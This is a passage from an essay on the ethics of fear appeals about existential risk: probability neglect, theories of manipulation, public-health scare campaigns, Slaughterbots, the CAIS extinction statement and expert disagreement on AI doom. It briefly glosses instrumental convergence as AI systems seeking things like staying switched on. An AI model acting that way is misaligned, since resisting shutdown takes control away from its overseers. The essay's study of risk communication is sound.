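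### Whether anyone can know how much fear is fitting

If the probability of extinction is too uncertain, perhaps no level of fear is proportionate. Suppose one careful researcher puts the chance at 0.1%, which means 8 million expected deaths, and another puts it at 20%, which means 1.6 billion. Fear proportionate to one estimate would be far too strong or far too weak for the other.

The best reply is that both estimates justify some fear and rule out indifference. Fritz argues in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety* that anxiety is fitting whenever a bad outcome is possible and a person's evidence doesn't settle whether it will happen. But a campaigner can't tell people that they should be terrified when some of the serious estimates warrant only mild concern. The reply also won't persuade anyone who, like LeCun, finds the whole idea preposterous, because that disagreement is about evidence,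 which no theory of emotion can settle.

A defender could also say that people should plan for the worst case when they can't assign probabilities. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that this can be sensible. But precautions have worst cases too. A worldwide ban on advanced AI might prevent extinction, or it might block a technology that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. People can't use the rule to decide when both choices could end in catastrophe.

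### Fear and the neglect of probability

Sunstein's main argument is a more serious objection to the claim that fear helps people understand their situation. He argues that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is, which he calls probability neglect.

In an experiment he describes, researchers asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For the same chances of a $20 penalty, the median answers were $1 and $18. If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents, so people offered roughly seventy times too much.

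The payments were imaginary, and Sunstein's own experiment gave weaker results. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, average payments rose by 173% among students who read a plain description of the cancer, and by 81% among those who read a gruesome one. The difference was in the direction he predicted but wasn't statistically significant.

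Other studies he cites had similar findings. In one, people's outrage about nuclear waste affected their sense of threat and intention to act about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. A vivid message could therefore help people understand how bad extinction would be but give them little sense of whether the chance of it is 1% or 50%.

The best reply is that calm people neglect probability too, in the opposite direction. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt when told that the chance of dying on a car trip was one in four million. Someone who takes 40,000 trips, or about two a day for 55 years, would have a 1% chance of being killed. The people in the study apparently treated a real danger as zero, and a frightening picture of a crash might have helped.

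Sunstein says that a government that wants people to worry about a genuine danger should describe the worst case rather than emphasise statistics. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he writes that reminders of real disasters can make people more likely to protect themselves. But this shows only that fear can lead to sensible precautions, not that it helps people judge a risk accurately. If the chance of extinction is 1%, someone who used to think it was zero and now feels sure that extinction is coming still misunderstands the risk.

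A campaigner who wants people to understand the danger therefore has to explain how likely it is as well as frighten them. The explanation will probably help less than the campaigner might hope. In the nuclear waste study, even after researchers compared the danger with normal levels, outrage had nearly as much effect as a 2,000-fold increase in risk.

### Narrow attention and drastic remedies

Fear focuses people's attention, which McQueen counts as one of its benefits. She quotes the philosopher Howard Curzer, who describes how a charging bull turns a pretty field into a flat, open space with one tree to climb. This focus helps someone escape a bull, but a government deciding what to do about AI or engineered viruses has many options, and most of them have side effects that a frightened person may overlook. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*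 that people facing a frightening risk often exaggerate the benefits of measures against it.

Jonas is an awkward example for defenders of fear. He thought survival might require limits on freedom, and took seriously the idea that a well-informed tyranny might handle the environmental crisis better than a democracy. Karl Popper publicly accused him of supporting authoritarian government. Ferguson mentions a more sympathetic reading, in which Jonas described tyranny to frighten people into acting before tyranny became necessary. But Jonas defended his doubts about democracy in his memoirs, which makes that reading harder to accept.

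McQueen replies that an appeal to fear doesn't have to offer only one remedy. A politician can warn of a hostile neighbour and then invite people to choose between negotiation, sanctions, new alliances and military action. Senator Joseph McCarthy, by contrast, gave Americans a choice between destruction and obedience to the security state. Campaigners could present several ways to reduce the risk of extinction, though many believe that only one would work.

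If fear of superintelligent AI is fitting, people have a reason to want to prevent the danger, but that doesn't show that a worldwide ban would succeed or do more good than harm. A drastic remedy can be right, as when people evacuate a burning building, but campaigners need a separate argument for it.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Counting expected deaths helped show why a 1% chance of extinction is fearsome, but the same reasoning seems to justify terror at almost anything. Suppose that extinction would prevent a thousand trillion future lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would then carry an expected loss of a million lives. Anyone who invented a barely possible way for the world to end could claim that people ought to be terrified of it.

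Fritz considers a case called Terrible Lottery, in which someone draws one slip from a thousand, and if it has your name on it, you lose your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Some anxiety seems fitting, and Fritz thinks it still would be with 100,000 slips. But Fritz points out that everyone faces a huge number of possible disasters, from cancer to war, and that trying to feel all the anxiety they merit would ruin almost anyone's life. A fear can therefore be fitting without being good to feel.

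That still doesn't explain why terror would be the wrong response to a one-in-a-billion chance. A better reply is that fitting fear doesn't have to grow in proportion to the expected loss. Terror pushes people to drop everything else and escape, and a tiny chance rarely gives an individual good reason to do that. Officials may still have good reason to act. In Sunstein's example, a single person can sensibly ignore a risk of one in 500,000, but the same risk would kill about 400 people in a population of 200 million.

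No one has a precise formula for how fear should grow with the size and likelihood of a loss. Campaigners who put the risk of extinction at 1% or more can still show that some fear is fitting, because a 1% chance of dying is frightening even to someone who never thinks about future generations. Campaigners who rely on a tiny probability of losing trillions of future people have a much weaker case for frightening anyone.

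### Fitting fear and honest appeals

An honest appeal doesn't try to make people more afraid than its authors think the danger warrants. But an appeal that produces fitting fear can still be impermissible. Suppose the risk really is 1%, and a charity invents a story about an AI system that almost wiped out a town. The charity has lied to its readers even if the story makes them exactly as worried as they should be.

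## The difference between frightening people and manipulating them

A campaigner can manipulate people without saying anything false. In *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), the philosopher Robert Noggle describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. An honest argument can do this too, so something else must distinguish manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of this difference into three groups, which say that manipulation bypasses people's reason, tricks them, or pressures them.

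The encyclopedia also lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative. One is to draw someone's attention to something they fear and heighten the fear until they change their mind. Almost every fear appeal fits that description, including true messages that make people no more afraid than they should be. Whether such messages are manipulative depends on which account of manipulation one accepts.

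### Getting round a person's reason

If subliminal advertising worked the way people imagine, it would clearly be manipulation, because a hidden "Drink Coke" would change what viewers bought without their thinking about it. But if manipulation has to bypass thought completely, hardly anything counts. A true and alarming page about extinction wouldn't, because its readers can still think it over, disagree or stop reading.

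Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give a looser definition of manipulation, as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. An openly frightening message isn't manipulative under this definition, because readers can tell that someone is trying to scare them. But the definition also excludes open nagging. When a teenager keeps asking for a new phone, the parents know exactly what the teenager wants, and many people would still call the nagging manipulation.

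Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence on a decision would cover the true message too, at least where the fear persuades people more than the facts do. It would also cover far too much else. Blumenthal-Barby, a bioethicist, argues that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, or of texting while driving, aren't obviously manipulative even when viewers learn nothing new from them. Asking a child how she would feel if someone hit her also appeals to feelings, and few people would object to it.

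Moti Gorin rejects the idea that manipulation must bypass reason. He defines it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", so whether influence is manipulative depends on how the manipulator goes about it. Suppose a charity tests twenty headlines and keeps the one that raises the most money. If the staff threw out the exaggerated ones first, they were still paying attention to whether readers had good reason to give. If they would have kept whichever headline raised the most, the winner looks manipulative on Gorin's account, even if it is true and proportionate.

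That verdict seems sensible, but the account also implies that dressing up for a job interview is manipulative. The candidate knows that one smart suit is very poor evidence of what they are like from day to day, yet it would be odd to call wearing it manipulation.

### Tricking people into the wrong fear

In 1996 Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that manipulation is an attempt to make someone fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by tricking him into false beliefs and baseless jealousy.

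This account favors honest fear appeals, because a true message that arouses fitting fear brings people closer to the ideal. But Noggle also has an ideal for attention, which people fall short of when they dwell on something less relevant to their choice. Campaigners can easily cause this. A donation page might accurately describe how people would starve after a nuclear war, when the reader needs to work out whether this particular charity can make a war less likely. The reader would then have true beliefs and reasonable fear, but would be focusing on the wrong thing.

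Supporters of this approach disagree about who decides what counts as falling short. Noggle and Claudia Mills go by the manipulator's own view, while Jason Hanna thinks the standard should be objective. The difference matters a great deal for extinction, because experts disagree so widely about the size of the risk. A campaigner might sincerely put it at 50% and frighten people accordingly, when the evidence supports only 0.1%. On Noggle's view she is mistaken but isn't manipulating anyone, while on Hanna's she may be manipulating people without knowing it. Noggle's version is closer to how most people use the word, though it is lenient toward anyone who has talked themselves into a high estimate. Anne Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

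Barnhill's definition also requires that the person fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically not in their self-interest. A doctor who exaggerates the danger of smoking to make a patient quit might therefore not count as manipulating the patient, who gains years of life. This looks like a counterexample to the definition, because a patient who found out could fairly complain of manipulation. Existential-risk organisations couldn't use this defence anyway, because someone who donates out of exaggerated fear mostly ends up with less money and more worry.

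Trickery also leaves out some of the most familiar cases. Teenagers who press a friend into smoking may not mislead the friend about anything.

### Pressing people until they give in

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best course but takes it to avoid upsetting the doctor. They call this kind of pressure manipulation and place it between persuasion and coercion.

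A true and frightening message doesn't usually put this kind of pressure on anyone, because the sender adds no penalty for ignoring it. The danger is the same whether or not the reader responds. The message becomes pressure if the sender makes refusal unpleasant, for example by phoning every evening.

Fear can also be a kind of pressure. A reader might give $50 just to make the feeling stop, even though they believe the money would do more good elsewhere. Noggle's newer theory, from 2025, covers this case. He now defines manipulation as influence that works by getting people to make mistakes, and thinks pressure does this by getting them to act against their own better judgement. It isn't clear that all pressure works this way. The patient might sensibly decide to take the pill to stay on good terms with the doctor.

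Pressure can't be the whole of manipulation either, since Iago hardly needs any.

### The manipulator's state of mind

Marcia Baron places the fault in the manipulator rather than the method. She treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, the habit of trying too hard, or in the wrong ways, to influence what other people do. Someone with the opposite vice would not try to stop a drunk guest from driving home. So keeping quiet about a real danger can also be a fault, and many people who warn of extinction would say their quieter colleagues are guilty of it.

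Baron also thinks that a person can manipulate others through recklessness, by being determined to get them to act and not caring enough about the means. On this view, a true and proportionate message could still be manipulative if the sender never checked that it was. The weakness of this view is that not every excess is manipulation. Someone who keeps offering a neighbour sound arguments after being asked to stop is a nuisance, but isn't manipulating them.

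Each of these accounts has a counterexample, and some philosophers have stopped looking for an account without one. Shlomo Cohen thinks that cases of manipulation only resemble each other to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Barnhill suggests that in practice it is often more useful to ask which feature of an influence bothers people and whether it should. That is probably the best approach to fear appeals, since a campaigner can fix a misleading picture or stop phoning people without knowing how to define manipulation.

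### Whether the stakes can justify manipulation

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an FBI interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. A campaigner might reason that if the interrogator may do that to save a city, others may do it to save the human species.

But the terrorist planted the bomb, while most people reading a campaign page have done nothing wrong. The interrogator also knows there is a bomb and that the prisoner can tell him where it is. The campaigner doesn't know how likely extinction is, or whether one more supporter would change that likelihood. And the interrogator has already tried giving reasons, whereas Wilson's pilot study suggests campaigners can raise concern with a plain explanation.

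People on any side could also use this argument. Those who are sure that a ban on advanced AI would block cures for deadly diseases, for example, could use it to justify manipulating the public into opposing one.

### How tobacco and AIDS divided public health

Health officials were arguing about the ethics of fear long before anyone campaigned about AI. Two public health professors, Amy Fairchild and Ronald Bayer, give a short history in Undark's *In Public Health’s Response to Covid, Fear Tactics Are a Misstep* (2021). From the late 19th century until the early 1920s, campaigners directed much of this fear at other people, with images that showed immigrants as germs at the country's gates and syphilis as seductive women with half-hidden skulls for faces. They also used images of flies menacing babies.

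Fear-based campaigning fell out of favour after the Second World War. According to Newswise, people were tired of hearing about nuclear annihilation, critics were attacking the political use of fear, and a well-known experiment had suggested that it backfires. After the Surgeon General's 1964 warning about smoking, officials relied at first on statistics. Fairchild compares this to "trying to put out a fire with a squirt gun", because tobacco companies spent so much on attractive advertising. Campaigners then returned to fear, using pictures of diseased lungs and of smokers breathing through holes in their throats, and smokers didn't organise against them.

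AIDS was different because people's fear of the disease was hard to separate from their fear of gay men, sex workers, drug users, and Black and Latino communities. Some also believed, wrongly, that they could catch it through casual contact. Activists and health officials largely agreed that frightening campaigns would make all of this worse, and some tried a gentler approach. *Love Carefully and Without 'Over-bearing Fears'* (Elizabeth, 2020) describes a British leaflet from 1987 that used a cartoon strip about a couple discussing condoms to teach teenagers to use them. An agony aunt wrote the introduction.

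Opinion shifted again after better drugs arrived in the 1990s and infections began to rise among young men from minorities. Some community groups and health agencies thought people had become complacent and needed a warning. *Are Scare Tactics Off the Table for Public Health Campaigns Targeting HIV?*, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, describes the clearest test of the two attitudes, which took place in New York City. In 2006 the city's health department ran "Cigarettes Are Eating You Alive", with close-ups of rotting organs, and the public mostly approved. One person called the advertisements "disgusting, horrible, and distasteful; and they helped".

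In 2010 the department tried the same thing with HIV. Black and Latino men in its focus groups had favoured a hard-hitting approach, and it had shown the plans to community leaders. The advertisement, "It's Never Just HIV", cut between nervous young gay men and gruesome images of dementia, brittle bones and anal cancer. Francisco Rogue of Gay Men's Health Crisis said it made gay men look like "disease-ridden vessels". The AIDS activist Larry Kramer called it "honest and true and scary, all of which it should be". By 2015 the city was promoting HIV tests with photographs of happy couples, as the school's *Four Public Health Ads That Frighten, Disgust, and Stigmatize* recounts.

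Rogue and Kramer could both be right. The diseases were real, but the advertisement could still have encouraged viewers to be disgusted by the people who had them. So a message can arouse fitting fear of a disease along with unfitting disgust at the people who have it.

### Autonomy, stigma and distress

Critics of fear-based campaigns say that fear interferes with people's ability to make their own decisions. Bradley (2011), in *Ethical Considerations on the Use of Fear in Public Health Campaigns*, imagines a family watching television who never agreed to see a distressing health advertisement and cannot opt out. He replies that they accepted the risk by turning on the television and can always change the channel, though he admits that advertisers work hard to keep people watching.

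BioEdge's *Does fear change behaviour?* quotes passages from a 2016 defence of fear in public health, in which Bayer and Fairchild argue that fear can "enhance autonomous choice". In their view, a smoker who has seen thousands of glamorous cigarette advertisements isn't choosing freely to begin with, and a shocking picture may restore some balance. They also think public health should put the well-being of the population first, which justifies making sure that people understand a risk "in their guts". But they reject deception and exaggeration, and still expect officials to consider the burden on vulnerable groups.

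The argument about autonomy applies fairly well to extinction when the facts are clear. Companies advertise AI as helpful and exciting, and a reader who has seen only the advertisements may need a scare. But fear helps people choose only if it moves them towards the truth, and nobody can show them the truth about extinction as doctors can about smoking. The argument from the population's well-being is even weaker for a private campaign group, because voters can't remove a non-profit's board as they can a government whose health department frightens them for no good reason.

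Stigma is less of a problem for messages about extinction because everybody is at risk, though a campaign can still stigmatize the people it blames. The tobacco researcher Simon Chapman (2018), in *Is it unethical to use fear in public health campaigns*, points out that hardly anyone objects to shaming drunk drivers or the owners of filthy restaurants. "Some people deserve to be stigmatized, apparently," he writes. But drunk drivers endanger others, while a woman who has lost her fingers to smoking mainly needs help. A campaign can use her story to frighten people without humiliating her. Bradley describes a New York advertisement in which a woman from the Bronx shows her hands, says that smoking led to twenty amputations, and ends with "I don't smoke anymore."

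A related complaint is that health campaigners force middle-class values on everyone else, which *Public health, pluralism, and the telos of political virtue* describes as a charge of cultural imperialism. The complaint has some force against a campaign about soft drinks but much less against a warning of extinction, because wanting to stay alive isn't specific to the middle class. People might still disagree about how much to give up for future generations.

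Gerard Hastings, Martine Stead and John Webb raised other objections in a 2004 paper on social marketing (using advertising methods for a social good). One, as Bradley presents it, is that causing anxiety and distress is wrong whatever society gains from it. This is too strict, because it would rule out telling patients that they have cancer, or at least telling them in a way they took seriously. Chapman asks whether we should stop showing what sunburn can do in case it offends people who like to tan.

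A better objection is that campaigners have to keep making the threat more intense to produce the same amount of fear. Bradley cites research in Australia and New Zealand in which people said that shocking road-safety advertisements had left them numb. Campaigners against extinction have already named the worst possible outcome, so they can strengthen their message only by describing extinction more vividly or by saying that it is closer or more likely. Someone who needs a stronger message every year might start to exaggerate how close or how likely it is.

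Hastings and his colleagues also worried that the public would come to associate a health agency with threats. He and a different co-author urged tobacco campaigners to use fewer emotional messages about the consequences of smoking, but Biener and Taylor disagreed in *The continuing importance of emotion in tobacco control media campaigns*.

### A test for hidden methods

Several public health ethicists have looked for conditions that a morally troubling campaign must meet, rather than accepting or rejecting all use of fear. *An overview of ethical frameworks in public health* summarises one such framework, by James Childress and others. It requires that the campaign works, that its benefits outweigh the wrong it does, that no alternative is less troubling and that the campaign does as little wrong as possible. Officials must also explain and justify the campaign to the public.

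That last condition suggests a simple test, which is whether the message would still work if the audience knew how and why someone had made it. If it wouldn't, that is a reason to suspect manipulation. Similarly, Alan Strudler thinks a method is manipulative if it changes what people do only because they are unaware of how it works.

The disclosure test is useful because campaigners can apply it without agreeing on a definition of manipulation. But, as three examples show, it misses some manipulation and flags some appeals that aren't manipulative.

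### A picture on a cigarette packet

Suppose a cigarette packet carried a photograph of a cancerous lung and the sentence "We chose this picture because we expect it to disgust you into smoking less." Most smokers have probably worked that out already. The pictures in Brewer's trial seem to have acted as reminders, and a reminder works even when you know its purpose. The packet should therefore pass the test of whether an appeal keeps its effect once its purpose is disclosed.

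A graphic warning on a cigarette packet also does well on most of the accounts. Its influence is open, and smoking is deadly enough to warrant serious fear. A picture of a rare disease could still mislead smokers about which harm they are likely to suffer. The warning is clearly wrong only on an account that forbids every non-rational influence, which is one more reason to doubt that account.

However, a heavy smoker sees the warning many times a day, which sounds a lot like nagging, and nagging also passes the disclosure test. The teenager who wants a phone could explain his whole strategy to his parents ("I'm going to keep asking until you're too tired to say no") and it would work just as well. So the test can catch trickery but misses open pressure, including a guilt trip that someone recognizes and gives in to anyway.

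The pictures on a cigarette packet give people a different reason to act than a teenager nagging for a phone does. A smoker who quits to avoid cancer is responding to the danger itself, while a parent who buys the phone to get some peace is responding to the nagging. If smokers were quitting mainly to avoid looking at the pictures, the packets would be much harder to defend.

### *Slaughterbots*

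In November 2017, as United Nations delegates met to discuss autonomous weapons, campaigners released *Slaughterbots*, a film of nearly eight minutes. In it, the head of a fictional company shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises faces and carries an explosive, which blows open a dummy's skull. Terrorists then get hold of similar drones and use them for mass killings. At the end, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, appears as himself and asks viewers to help stop such weapons. The danger in the film falls well short of extinction, but the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, paid for it.

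Russell explained how he came to make the film in an interview with Lucien Crowder (2017) of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A senior official at the US Defense Department had told him, in all seriousness, that autonomous weapons wouldn't take over the world like the machines in the *Terminator* films. Russell was afraid instead that a few people could launch as many of these weapons as they liked, because no human has to steer each one. He wrote a one-page outline, and a production company turned it into a script and came up with the salesman.

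A month later Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Defense Department's policy on such weapons, attacked the film in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He thought it worked as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his main points. He found four of the film's assumptions questionable at best: that governments would mass-produce these drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nothing could stop the drones, that governments couldn't keep them from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise huge coordinated attacks. He said chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film, and argued that hobby drones were already too common for anyone to keep crude versions of the weapon out of terrorists' hands.

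Russell, Aguirre and colleagues (2018) answered him point by point in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*. They noted that factories were already mass-producing a small armed drone, the Switchblade, and that the US Air Force had released a swarm of 103 unarmed drones from three fighter jets. They doubted that a defence would appear quickly. Britain had every reason to find one during the Blitz, they wrote, but after 40,000 bomber sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective. Russell had told Crowder that a treaty wouldn't stop terrorists from making a few drones but would keep large quantities off the market, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for poison gas.

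By February 2018 the argument had narrowed. In a further reply, which CNAS (2018) published in part, Scharre wrote that both sides agreed about what was technically possible but disagreed about how people and institutions would react. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) he predicted more and larger drone attacks by armed groups, though not on a scale that would count as mass destruction. The technology has since come closer to what the film showed. Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that drones able to hunt civilians indiscriminately are now very nearly practical. But even a prediction that proves accurate can have been presented unfairly to its audience at the time.

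*Slaughterbots* would probably still work if viewers knew how and why Russell's group had made it. Some might be a little less afraid. Even Crowder assumed that the drone in the opening scene was a real remote-controlled one, and said "My goodness" when Russell told him it was entirely computer-generated. But people often cry at films they know to be fiction, and viewers who reach the end of *Slaughterbots* learn what its makers want from them.

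Yet passing the disclosure test does not answer Scharre's objection. A viewer could know about the computer graphics, the funding and the treaty campaign and still not know whether chicken wire would stop the drones. The test covers how and why a message was made, so it misses bad assumptions that the makers sincerely hold. It also misses errors that disclosure does not correct. People who neglect probability when they are frightened will probably still do so after learning that the film was meant to frighten them.

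The accounts of manipulation disagree about Russell. He believed that the danger was real, so on Noggle's 1996 account he manipulated nobody. On an objective account like Hanna's, whether he did depends on whether Scharre was right. Baron's idea of recklessness comes closest to what is wrong with the film. When Crowder asked whether the salesman's boast that nothing could stop the drones was just salesmanship, Russell said "of course, he would say that" and added that he didn't know of any effective defence. He then admitted that some of the research was classified and that he knew nothing about it. The film is a fair warning about what someone could build, but viewers heard the boast without that admission, and the filmmakers could have let a second character express some doubt. The Future of Life Institute released a sequel in 2021, which Will Jones (2021) introduced in *Special Newsletter*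 as a new warning about the spread of these weapons.

### A talk that starts with jobs and children

A speaker might spend ten minutes telling a room of voters about AI, lost jobs and chatbots that have harmed children, while the audience nods along. If she then said that AI might kill everyone, people who would have laughed at the idea an hour earlier would take it seriously because she had been right so far. Everything she said would be true or honestly believed. Engagious tested a script with roughly this structure.

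If she opened by saying, "I'm starting with jobs because you'll trust me more when I get to extinction," some of the audience would resent it, and she might lose the trust she hoped to build. So the talk may well fail the disclosure test. Whether it deserves to fail depends on facts about the speaker that the audience can't see.

One test for manipulation is whether a method would still work if the speaker explained it first, but this test can wrongly count harmless methods as manipulative. Suppose a campaigner talks about jobs and children before she turns to existential risk. If she cares about jobs and children for their own sake, she is moving from the familiar to the strange, as any good teacher does. Announcing her plan would put people off mainly because it sounds calculating. Similarly, a nurse who chats about the weather to distract a child from an injection would have less success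 if she first explained why she was doing it.

If the speaker thinks that jobs are trivial and would do nothing to protect them, the same words are manipulative. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and this speaker is pretending to share the audience's worries in order to use them. She also gives people what Mills would call a bad reason disguised as a good one, because being right about chatbots and teenagers is weak evidence that she can predict the behaviour of machines that don't exist yet.

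Most real campaigners are probably somewhere in between. Trippenbach and colleagues openly advise campaigners to use everyday harms to win laws that also cover catastrophes, though few of the voters they hope to persuade will read that advice. A campaigner could follow it honestly if the laws would help with the everyday harms. It becomes a trick if campaigners are ready to drop those parts of the bill as soon as they have the votes for the rest.

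It is better to ask whether people who learned how and why someone had made the message would have good reason to object than whether it would still work. That test takes more judgement, but it correctly treats the nagging teenager as manipulative and the nurse as not. To meet it, the speaker can say at the start that she will talk about jobs and children, which worry her, and then about something stranger that worries her more. When she gets to extinction, she can give separate evidence for it instead of relying on the nods.

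## Honesty about a risk nobody can measure

A speaker can't tell an audience the true probability of human extinction, because nobody knows it. She can still be honest about what she believes, how sure she is and who disagrees with her. Campaigners commonly fail at this in five ways:

- stating a falsehood
- claiming more confidence than they have
- presenting the worst case as the expected one
- leaving out contrary expert opinion
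- letting images imply what the words do not say

Most of these failings don't require a sentence that a fact-checker would mark as wrong.

### One belief in five versions

Suppose a speaker believes there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years. She is very unsure of the figure and wouldn't be surprised if someone better informed put it at 1% or 40%. She could tell an audience any of these things:

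1. "AI will kill everyone within ten years."
2. "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years."
3. "AI could kill everyone within ten years," followed by a twenty-minute account of an engineered plague.
4. "I'd say 10%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize, calls that reasonable."
5. "We take this risk seriously," on a poster of an empty playground.

If a campaigner thinks humanity will probably survive the decade, her claim that "AI will kill everyone" is false by her own standards. She may mean "will" only as emphasis, but a listener who takes it literally might stop paying into a pension.

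"There is a 10% chance" gives her real number but makes it sound as well tested as a weather forecast. Forecasters can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the many days they gave a 10% chance of rain, but nobody can check an estimate of extinction that way. She could fix this by saying "My best guess is 10%, but I could be badly wrong." The fault is mild, and giving a number is still better than calling the risk "serious", which could mean anything from one in a thousand to nine in ten.

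"AI could kill everyone" is true, but it would also be true if the chance were one in a million. After hearing about the plague for twenty minutes, many listeners will assume she expects it to happen, especially if fear makes people neglect probability, as Sunstein argues. Citing 800 million expected deaths would add to the confusion, since she thinks the most likely outcome is no extinction. She can describe the plague fairly if she also says it probably won't happen.

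Her remark about Hinton leaves out sceptics such as Yann LeCun. She doesn't have to list every sceptic, but she should mention that they exist if the audience would otherwise rely too much on Hinton, and here it probably would.

One way to judge the poster is to put what its picture suggests into words. She doesn't believe that the children will soon be gone, so she shouldn't suggest it with a photograph either.

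An honest campaigner might say, "My best guess is one in ten, but nobody can measure this, and some leading researchers think the chance is close to zero." That takes about ten seconds to say and would fit on a poster, though it probably wouldn't make a very good one.

### How far the experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI range from effectively zero, according to LeCun, to 99%, according to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Averaging the two gives about 50%, which neither would accept. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade falls between them.

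In the largest survey Field describes, the research group AI Impacts questioned thousands of people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. A campaigner can report that figure truthfully, and so can a sceptic who stresses that most respondents did not put the chance that high. A catastrophe also needn't mean extinction, so "40% of AI researchers see a serious risk of extinction" would overstate the result.

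Of the 111 AI experts in Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone could consistently think that a 2% risk deserves attention and that talk of 50% is absurd. But the public would get a very different idea of what experts think if they heard only the first figure than if they heard only the second.

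These surveys have problems that an honest speaker should know about. Field emailed 1,090 people, and only about 10% replied. If worried experts made up 20% of the people contacted and were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up 33% of the replies. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to. Field points out that answers to earlier surveys changed with the definition of advanced AI, and that ChatGPT's release shifted opinion so much that results from a few years ago may no longer hold.

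It is also unclear who counts as an expert. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents knew the least about such concepts. Field concludes that campaigners should explain the concepts better. That might help, but the causation could run the other way, because people who find a theory silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The safety researchers knew some standard machine-learning concepts less well than their colleagues did. Skill at building AI is also different from skill at predicting its effects on the world, which nobody has had a chance to demonstrate.

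### A sentence that hundreds of experts could sign

The Center for AI Safety avoided this disagreement in 2023 by leaving the probability out of its one-sentence statement. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both agree to make it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that he kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*.

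The sentence is honest because it states a priority that the signatories held and doesn't claim more certainty than they had. But the headline on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", compares the risks themselves rather than the priority they should get. A signatory might think extinction from AI much less likely than nuclear war and still want governments to give it equal attention, because it would be worse or because so few people were working on it. ControlAI's "on par with nuclear war" headline also compared the risks themselves.

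The press release also presented the signatures as "establishing" that the risk was one of the world's most important problems. A list of names can show that many serious people are worried, but not how many others declined to sign or what they thought. To its credit, the Center noted that leaders from Meta, where LeCun then worked, had not signed.

Vincent reports in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that Hendrycks told ABC Australia the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". It does, and it also deserves to know the odds, or at least that the signatories couldn't have agreed on them.

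### A book title that its authors mean

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) chose a title that leaves almost no room for doubt, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and they add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

The title is a conditional, not a forecast that everyone will die. Someone could be 95% sure of it and still put the chance of extinction from superintelligence in the next ten years at about 10%, the same as the speaker in the example, if they think there is an 11% chance that anyone builds it in that time. Readers who see only the title in a shop window may well miss this.

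Some people who share Yudkowsky and Soares's worries about AI still dislike the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The title is reasonable*, an essay defending it, separates three of the critics' complaints: that the two exaggerate, that they are overconfident, and that the most eye-catching view crowds out more careful ones. The essay answers the first complaint convincingly by pointing out that Yudkowsky and Soares have written for years as if they believe the title, so they aren't lying.

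Overconfidence is harder to judge. People who claim more confidence than they have are being dishonest, while people who have more confidence than the evidence supports are only mistaken. Yudkowsky and Soares may be mistaken, but they mostly report the confidence they have. The only exception is their book's title, which sounds more certain than they are. In their online supplement, which the essay quotes, they say the title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude" and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, although a doctor might conceivably save him.

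That comparison makes the title sound better supported than it is. We know what poison does because people have drunk it, but nobody has ever built a superintelligence. *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the book's website, defends the book's confidence by arguing that stories with a happy ending all need the future to follow one narrow path when it could go many other ways. But the number of bad paths alone doesn't show that a bad outcome is likely. Nearly every way of putting an aircraft's parts together would produce something that can't fly, yet flights usually land safely because engineers know which way works. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody knows how to find the safe path for superintelligence. They may be right, but then their confidence depends on that claim, which other experts dispute.

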